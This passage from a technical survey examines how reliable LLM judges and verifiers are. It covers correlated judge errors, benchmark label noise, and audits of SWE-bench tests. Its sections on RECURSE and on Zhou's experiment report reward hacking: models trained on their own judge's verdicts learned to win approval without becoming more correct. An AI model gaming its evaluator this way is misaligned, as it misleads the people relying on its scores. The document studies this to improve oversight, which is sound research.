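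Wen and colleagues then gave participants harder questions and let Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models write the answers and the critiques. The results include the following:

| Human accuracy | Alone | After model answers | After model critiques | After model critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
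| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from seeing the model's answers. Critiques add one to five correct answers out of 64, and in these three cases the next level lowers the count by one to three. Differences this small could be due to chance.

When a chain contains only models, their own accuracy matters more. On the mathematics questions, the 72B model was right 63.3% of the time when it answered, 61.7% when it criticised answers and 64.1% when it criticised critiques. The 7B model gained more, especially in English, where its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 64.8%. Wen and colleagues conclude that people benefit from higher levels of criticism, but that current models are notably limited at this task.

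### A judge trained by its own copy

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train a judge, using a copy of it as the checker. The judge receives a response and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and rules yes or no on each criterion. The copy scores this judgment from 0 to 4, and that score is the judge's only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new weights.

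The first design failed because the checker also answered yes or no to each criterion. Training made the model more likely to output "yes", so the checker, which was the same model, approved more judgments. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker instead gave a single score, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. Changing the output format removed this shortcut, but the judge could still learn to exploit other weaknesses it shares with the checker.

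Liu and colleagues therefore use human labels to decide when to stop. People verified the correct verdicts for 100 prompts with about 250 criteria. Every ten steps, the researchers compute

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3},$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy on these criteria and $e$ is the checker's average error, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the judge gets three of four criteria right, the correct score is 3, so a checker that gives 4 has an error of 0.25. The checker's term counts double because training compares the scores of different judgments of the same response, and an error in either score can distort the comparison. The labels never enter the reward, but they determine which version of the judge to keep.

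For the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, $V$ was highest at step 130. The values of $V$ below follow from the accuracy and checker error that Liu and colleagues report:

| | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error (0–4 scale) | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| $V$ | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on medical responses | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
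| Accuracy on comparisons of two responses | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

After step 130, the judge continued to improve on the 100 prompts but got worse on other material. Late in training, the checker gave high scores to mediocre judgments and sometimes invented quotations to justify them. With Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, results peaked at step 160 and declined less by step 200.

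A simpler rule would be to keep the version with the highest accuracy on the 100 prompts. For Qwen, this would have selected step 180, which averaged 5.4 points below the best achievable results on other tests, compared with 1.2 points for step 130. For Gemma, both rules selected step 160. Only the Qwen run therefore provides evidence that tracking the checker helps.

Liu and colleagues also tried other checkers for the 9B judge. Accuracy on the 100 prompts reached only 62.7% with a copy that kept its original weights, and 73.1% with a separate 27B model, almost as high as with the updated copy. Compared with the updated copy, the 27B checker produced a worse judge of medical responses (79.8% instead of 85.9%) but a slightly better judge of paired responses and summaries. These results only partly support the paper's claim that the updated copy outperforms an external checker.

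### How many independent votes a panel is worth

The usual way to quantify shared errors is the effective number of votes. Suppose $k$ judges have the same error rate, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error on an item, coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, then the variance of the average of all $k$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

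For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

A panel of $k$ judges is equivalent to $k$ independent votes if $\rho$ is 0, and to one vote if $\rho$ is 1. For values in between, the panel is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent votes, however many judges it has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $\rho$ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The trusted label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise this above 2.6.

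The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene model and weighting judges by accuracy, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

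Some of this correlation may come from the labels. If the annotators' majority is wrong about an item, every judge that gets it right counts as making the same error. This is a particular concern because Kohli deliberately included many items the annotators disagreed on.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges were five small open models, each with two prompts, and together they were worth 3.51 independent votes. Label errors seem to matter little, since randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation only to 0.226.

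Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were therefore worth only 1.41 independent votes. The errors of three Gemini models, all from Google, had a lower correlation of 0.42, so using different providers did not make errors more independent in this comparison.

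A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. The formula describes how much the average of the judges' errors varies, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. When they combined six frontier models with five open ones, the panel had 3.83 effective votes and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges had only 1.41 effective votes but did slightly better, at 93.3%.

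### A meta-verifier built like its verifier

The same correlation shows how many of a verifier's mistakes a similar meta-verifier will miss. Suppose both judge the same items, give one of two verdicts, and are wrong at the same rate $e$. The meta-verifier then repeats a share

$$e + \rho(1-e)$$

of the verifier's errors. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, as for the three frontier judges, the share is 60%. This is 7.4 times what independent errors would give, and close to the factor of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues measured directly.

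The table applies the formula to an error rate of 8%. The last column gives the share of wrong verdicts among those the two agree on.

| Correlation | Errors repeated | Wrong when both agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.38 | 43% | 3.8% |
| 0.56 | 60% | 5.1% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100% | 8.0% |

The middle value of 0.38 is about what Hossain and colleagues found for two versions of a small model that differed only in their random training seed. A meta-verifier made by retraining the verifier with a new seed would therefore miss many of the verifier's errors, although the exact share would depend on the error rate.

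A good meta-verifier has to be accurate as well as different from the judge it checks. Errors by frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs. If a small judge checks 1,000 verdicts from a frontier judge with an 8% error rate, it will dispute about 44 of the 80 wrong verdicts and also about 300 right ones. A second frontier judge, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first judge's, will dispute about 32 wrong verdicts and 32 right ones. The verdicts that the checker accepts are wrong slightly more often with the small judge (5.6%) than with the second frontier judge (5.1%).

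These calculations assume that the meta-verifier judges the items for itself. If it also reads the verifier's reasons, it might notice a gap in them, but it might also accept a plausible mistake.

### A model that learned to convince its judge

The measurements of shared errors used fixed judges and ordinary answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines what happens when a model trains on its own judge's verdicts. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem in a set and judged them without a reference solution. Training then favoured accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhou measured accuracy against the correct final answers, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

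After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of answers the judge approved. Accuracy then rose by 3 points, and the gap between it and the judge's pass rate stopped widening. Using the judge's verdicts as the reward therefore caused the false improvement.

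The new errors also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, the last three judges all accepted 55% of wrong answers. The figure would have been 47% if they had accepted wrong answers independently, so shared errors account for 8 percentage points, and most of the problem is that each judge accepts too much. Rewarding the model only when all three approved raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three from 41% to 73%, and the 14B judge, which was not part of the reward, accepted 85% of them.

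Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite this experiment to show why testing on new problems is not enough if the test's judge shares the training judge's bias. They show that such a test misstates the true improvement by $\lambda$ times the increase in that bias, if its other errors average out to zero, where $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (the test's judge shares none of the bias) to 1 (it shares all of it). In Zhou's experiment, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 26 points for the model's own judge and by 15 for Gemma, which suggests a $\lambda$ of about 0.6. An evaluator who relied on Gemma would have reported an improvement of about 12 points in a model that had not improved.

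Zhou designed the experiment to leave a lot of room for false acceptance by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so convincing errors can inflate the pass rate less when the model is more accurate. When the model could reason at length, its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. With Gemma as both writer and judge, the false improvement appeared in three of five training runs.

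Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a smaller Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and select those it judged correct. The selected programs were hardly better than the others, but the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of programs that passed the tests was 59 points, up from 20 when one program was taken at random.

### Answering before judging

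Even when told to recompute the answer and reject it if in doubt, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required the same judge to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of them, even though the other answer was visible throughout. The result was the same on the full test set when the judge solved each problem without seeing the other answer, and it still accepted 97% of the correct answers. Solving the problem first made the judge far more accurate, although Ma and colleagues would count verdicts that change after such preliminary reasoning as evidence of bias.

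A judge that works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate is therefore at most its own error rate on these problems, which was about 7%. When Zhou used this method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented false improvement, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

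Writing a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding task, it reduced the gap between pass rate and test results from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had written the programs, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong too.

The exact comparison also requires a short final answer. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share no lines, so a judge that has written its own proof still has to assess the other one.

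## Comparisons of verifiers with expert labels

Measuring how often a judge is wrong about proofs in ordinary language requires comparing its verdicts with those of people who can follow the argument. Kong and colleagues did this with VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests judges.

### What the experts marked

VerifierBench contains 888 proofs written by language models. Experts with PhD-level training in mathematics read each proof as a whole and distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable errors, which are local and need only a small correction. In one example, a model tries to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof has shown that a shortest curve would have to be a circle but never shows that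 one exists.

A proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error. A judge that accepts a sound proof with a notation slip therefore makes a false acceptance, even though many mathematicians would also accept the proof. Kong and colleagues do not report how many proofs contain only recoverable errors.

The proofs are also harder to judge than average. Before the experts saw them, the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B judged each proof several times, and the researchers kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Error rates on VerifierBench are therefore probably higher than on ordinary proofs, especially for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which is one of the eleven models tested.

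### Strict and lenient judges

Each model judged every proof four times. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, then scored each judgment against the expert's annotation, on the same 0-to-1 scale used in training AdvancedMathBench's own verifier. The last two columns are based on these scores, and the others only on the verdicts.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Specificity with reasons | Balanced F1 with reasons |
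|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 85.3% | 57.5% | 45.2% | 57.8 |

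Scoring the reasons as well as the verdicts lowers the average specificity by 12.3 points and the average balanced F1 by 9.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest final score, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful. The reported error counts imply that a little under half of the proofs are invalid, so each specificity estimate is uncertain by four or five points.

The reasons were faulty more often than the 12.3-point drop suggests, because a correct rejection with imperfect reasons still gets half or three quarters of a point. Correct rejections averaged 45.2/57.5, or 0.79 points. The share of them with imperfect reasons is therefore between 43%, if all of those got half a point, and 86%, if all of those got three quarters.

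Kong and colleagues also examined the mistakes two of the judges made. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it might reject a proof for leaving out a routine derivation that mathematicians normally omit. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. The errors both judges missed most often were logical leaps, which are important intermediate claims made without justification. These made up 46% of the errors GPT-5.5 missed, compared with 13% for wrong calculations.

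A model that writes good proofs is not necessarily a good judge of them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models' scores for writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their specificity but only 0.21 with their balanced F1. The better writers rejected more invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more valid ones. (The correlation with sensitivity was −0.49, which could be due to chance with only eleven models.)

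### One model with and without an answer key

As a judge, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs, but it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time as the meta-verifier, when it had the expert's annotation as an answer key.

The contrast is large, but these two percentages exaggerate it. As a judge, gpt-oss-120b accepted nearly all the valid proofs, so it judged roughly 69% of all proofs correctly, a fairer figure to compare with 96.7%. The meta-verifier also has many easy cases, because it is instructed to treat the expert's annotation as the truth and not to grade the proof again. The score is 0 if the judge and the expert give opposite verdicts, and 1 if both accept the proof.

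The meta-verifier has to compare reasons only when both reject the proof. At the judges' average specificity, this happens in about 27% of cases. If the meta-verifier made all its mistakes in these comparisons, it would get about 12% of them wrong. Kong and colleagues don't report how many assessments the humans checked or give separate agreement rates for easy and difficult cases, so its true error rate on them could be anywhere up to about 12%.

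Even so, the contrast shows that most of the difficulty lies in assessing the mathematics. gpt-oss-120b can usually tell whether two descriptions refer to the same error, but it often fails to find the error when given only the proof.

The 96.7% doesn't show how well gpt-oss-120b would do as a meta-verifier without the annotations as an answer key. It would have to decide for itself whether a reported error is real, which its instructions in this study forbid. When a judge reported no errors, gpt-oss-120b would have to search the proof for them, a task at which it caught only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. Checking a reported error may be easier than finding it, as the DeepSeekMath-V2 team observed, but VerifierBench does not measure this. A direct test would have gpt-oss-120b assess the same judgments with and without the annotations, and compare both sets of assessments with the experts'.

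### The same judge on another model's answers

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests whether a judge's error rates on one model also hold for another, using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions and explained their reasoning. A judge then read the reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. The trusted labels came from the exam's answer key. A third of the questions formed the calibration set and the rest formed the test set.

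The results for the judge Mistral Large were:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on Gemma / Qwen | 74.6% / 98.8% | 88.7% / 94.7% |
| Specificity on Gemma / Qwen | 34.8% / 39.5% | 50.9% / 56.9% |
| True lead of Gemma over Qwen | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Lead according to raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Lead after correcting both with Qwen's labels | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate, labels for both | +14.2 | −0.7 |

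In biology, the judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's test answers, and 76.6% were actually correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using error rates measured on Qwen, gives an estimated accuracy of about 25%. The judge wrongly rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers, but the rate used in the correction was only about 1%. Using labels for both models at least ranked them correctly, although the 95% interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points did not contain the true lead.

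The mathematics result is more worrying because the usual warning sign, a clear difference in the judge's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) between the models, was absent. $J$ was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.52 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. An evaluator who shared the labels between the models for this reason would have reported that Gemma was worse by 3.0 to 15.6 points, when the two models were practically equal.

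A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that the cause lies in those answers rather than in one judge. The labels may also be part of the cause, since the exam's key shows whether the final letter is right, while the judges assessed the reasoning. A judge that rejects a lucky guess with poor reasoning would be following its instructions, but this would count as a false rejection in the comparison.

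### A new version of the judge

Evaluators also replace judges, often because a company releases a newer version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The judges chose the better of two responses on three datasets, whose labels came from people's choices or from the dataset's design. Comparing each judge with the next larger or newer model in its series on each dataset gave 18 tests.

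Only two of the 18 steps brought a statistically significant gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest, where accuracy on the adversarial dataset LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax releases differed significantly from the one before. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose by 21.5 points on LLMBar but fell by 1 point on PandaLM, which has more general comparisons.

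A judge's error rates can change even when its accuracy does not change significantly, so it is not safe to keep using the old rates. Suppose a new version of a judge raises sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers specificity from 0.7 to 0.6. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, both versions are right 75% of the time. But if 30% of a model's answers are correct, the new version accepts 55% of all the answers, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 50% instead of 30%.

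A change of judge needs no new human labels because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, an evaluator can run the new judge on the items that people have already labeled. Evaluating a new model takes more human labeling, because people have to label its answers before anyone can check whether the judge treats them differently.

### Another kind of task

A judge's error rates can change within one benchmark. On the doctoral-level problems in VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 53% of the valid proofs, compared with 79% on the full set. The percentages imply that this subset has 46 valid proofs, so the 53% figure is uncertain by about 14 points, but the drop is too large to be due to chance alone. Applying the full-set rates to doctoral-level proofs would underestimate how many correct ones the judge rejects.

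Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study how well calibration carries over between tasks. Thirteen judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including arithmetic, code and summaries. The researchers fitted a formula in one area to bring a judge's probabilities closer to the actual frequency of correct answers, then applied it in another area. This did harm in 34% of the transfers. A simpler formula fitted to just 16 labeled answers from the new area did harm in 9%.

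It was also hard to predict which transfers would fail. The difference in accuracy between the two areas had a correlation of only 0.25 with the error after transfer, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A statistical test designed to prove that an old formula no longer works detected only 13% of failures, even with 1,024 labels. Fitting a new formula with 16 labels was therefore more useful than testing the old one with 1,024.

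These figures do not apply directly to sensitivity and specificity. Fitting a formula with one adjustable number takes less data than estimating two error rates, and 16 labels would leave each rate uncertain by 30 percentage points or more. The study also used only 40 items per area and took its labels from fixed rules, such as unit tests for code, rather than from people.

### When the labels are wrong

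The comparisons so far treat the labels as correct. If a share $h$ of the labels is wrong and a verifier disagrees with the labels on a share $d$ of the items, its true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$|d-h| \le e \le d+h,$$

by the same argument that bounded a judge's error rate through a reference verifier. For instance, gpt-oss-120b disagreed with the human experts on 3.3% of the assessments. If 3% of the experts' assessments were wrong, its true error rate could be anything from 0.3% to 6.3%.

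The lower limit applies if gpt-oss-120b was right wherever the experts were wrong, in which case the experts' mistakes account for nearly all the disagreements. The upper limit applies if it repeated all of the experts' mistakes, which then appeared as agreement. If the errors were independent and there were only two possible verdicts, the true error rate would be 0.32%, close to the lower limit. Values near the upper limit require shared errors. Checking more assessments would make the 3.3% disagreement rate more precise, but it would not narrow the range caused by the wrong labels.

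Label errors distort a verifier's measured error rates most when one kind of item is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are incorrect and the experts mislabel 3% of each kind. They then label about 77 items incorrect, but only 48 or 49 of those are incorrect. A perfect verifier would accept the other 28 or so, and its measured specificity would be 63%.

### How often experts disagree

Nobody can observe $h$ directly, but disagreement between experts puts a lower bound on it. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, includes judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response meets a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments on 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by two physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If each case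 has a right answer, their average error rate must be at least about 11%, so a perfect grader would disagree with individual physicians at least that often.

HealthBench's developers compared grading by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with grading by physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, which measures how well it identified met and unmet criteria, giving both equal weight even if one is rare. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. The developers evidently measured this differently from the 22.5% disagreement rate, which corresponds to 77.5% agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that either was usually right.

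Replacing a few unusual physicians would not resolve the disagreement, because consistent differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the individual case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, but were not higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of its variation.

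*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement. Physicians split the expected answer to each medical question into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a source passage. Three other physicians and an automated grader then made 1,296 judgments on one model's responses. The grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the physicians' majority vote. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The comparison is fairly even because both scores are measured against what amounts to a majority of three physicians.

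More specific criteria may explain part of the improvement over HealthBench, but the graders, questions and responses also differ. Agreement was weakest on whether a response applied the medical evidence correctly to the patient. The grader scored 0.848 there and the physicians 0.801, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a higher score on such ambiguous judgments does not show that the grader is better. They tested the grader only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses to questions about laboratory reports. The benchmark uses it to score nine other models as well, and nearly half of the available points come from a different type of question, on which nobody compared the grader with physicians.

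Mathematicians disagree about proofs too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the expert grades as well as the experts agreed with each other. Graders disagree less when they only have to call a proof right or wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90.4% for competitions that grade this way, which implies that graders are wrong on average at least about 4.8% of the time.

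For graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports values of Cohen's kappa between experts from 0.48 to 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest and highest values come from the same two experts, who agreed less when the models had been prompted to reason step by step. GPT-5's proofs scored 82% with a language model as the judge and 81% with the experts. The judge's and experts' scores were further apart for every other model, and even similar totals can hide opposite errors on individual proofs.

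A judge can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620 on a set of answers to technical questions, compared with 0.562 between people, so these labels leave little room to measure further improvement in judges. On PandaLM, people reached 0.920 and the best judge only 0.753, a gap that human disagreement cannot explain.

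Some of VerifierBench's expert labels may also be wrong, and Kong and colleagues do not report how often their experts agreed with each other. If 5% of the labels were wrong, GPT-5.5, which disagreed with the experts on about 24% of the proofs, would still be wrong on at least 19%. If those label errors were equally common among valid and invalid proofs, a perfect judge would have a measured specificity of about 94%, far above the 73.8% of the best judge in the study. Label errors at that rate therefore cannot explain why the judges accepted so many invalid proofs. They may matter more for GPT-5.5's false rejections, because Kong and colleagues attribute nearly all of these to excessive strictness, and a stricter expert might have agreed with GPT-5.5 on some.

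Having more experts label each proof would reduce such errors if the experts worked independently. If three experts were each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of the proofs. But VerifierBench's annotators could see several reviews by language models while labeling. They were instructed not to trust these reviews by default, but a persuasive review could have led an expert to overlook the same flaw as the models. The comparison would then count a shared mistake as a correct verdict. Having other experts label a random sample of the proofs without seeing the reviews would show how often this happened.

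## Audits of verifiers already in use

Most benchmarks use a test suite or an answer key to judge answers, and developers may report scores for years before anyone systematically checks those judgments. Audits published in 2026 found faults in at least 16% of the problems in one widely used benchmark, about 30% in another and 42% in a third. Experts had reviewed at least two of the three benchmarks before release.

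### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from the histories of open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue description and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a patch, a code change that resolves the issue. The verifier is a test suite from the project's own solution. The model can't see the tests, and its patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

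OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of unfair tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

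The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4%. In 49 of them, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one problem import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one of these, the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

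The 59.4% does not apply to the full set, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. If the engineers were right about the 82 problems they called flawed, at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. The share would be 89% if all 362 unaudited problems were flawed too, and the audit can't narrow this range. Since o3 consistently passed the tests for the unaudited problems, few of those tests can be impossible to pass, but they could easily be too lenient.

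The additional team rechecked only reported issues, and OpenAI describes no recheck of the 56 problems judged to have no issues. Like the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, this recheck protects against invented faults but not missed ones.

### Passing from memory

Some models can pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the full set. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from the software's release notes. Tests like this favour models trained on the solution over equally skilled models that weren't.

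OpenAI used a chain of models to look for such memories. GPT-5 received each problem's official solution and had 15 turns to make another model reveal what it remembered. A judge rated how much the model revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published. All the models tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems. This chain also checks only positive findings, so it can't show how many memories GPT-5 failed to bring out.

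### Faults in the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* strongly advised against switching. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and quotes analyses by Anthropic's model Claude as evidence. According to the post, the most common issue is lenient tests, some of which barely check the required behaviour. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation token and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so a patch could pass without making the requested change.

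In another task, the tests preserve a mistake from the original code. The function `IsNotOneOf` should return true when a value is missing from a list. The tests expect it to return false for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so they reject correct code. A reader can confirm this example by hand, but the post's excerpts don't show how often Claude was right about the other tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed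 each flagged task.

The review with agents found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% are broken. (In a comment on the LessWrong post, a reader who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Lenient tests would not count towards this figure, because they don't make a task unsolvable.)

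The two reviews partly check each other, but they are not independent. The engineers formed their own judgment first, but could then read the automated analysis before choosing a label. A persuasive analysis could have influenced them, as it could have influenced the annotators of VerifierBench. The engineers also reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. Mixing in unflagged tasks without telling them would have shown how often they call a sound task broken.

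OpenAI does not describe any review of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, and any broken tasks among them would add to the total. If the engineers had reviewed a random sample of 60 and found no faults, the rule of three would have put the share of broken tasks among the 445 below 5%, or about 22 tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass

An audit that examines only failures can catch tests that are too strict, because they reject good patches, but it misses tests that are too lenient, because the bad patches they accept are recorded as passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was therefore unlikely to find lenient tests, which make a problem easier to pass and so less likely to be among the 138 problems it examined.

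The audit of SWE-bench Pro looked for lenient tests, but its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, lenient tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault. The figure from the review with agents was 4.1%, or about 30 tasks, the largest difference between the two reviews. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither figure includes lenient tests that the filter missed. The figures also count faulty tasks rather than wrong patches, and a lenient test does no harm if every patch it checks is correct.

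Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model's patches are correct for 400 of 500 problems. The tests reject 40 of the correct patches and accept 40 of the wrong ones, so the reported score is still the correct 80%. An auditor who examines only the 100 rejected patches finds the 40 correct ones and raises the score to 88%, which is too high because the 40 wrong patches that passed still count as correct.

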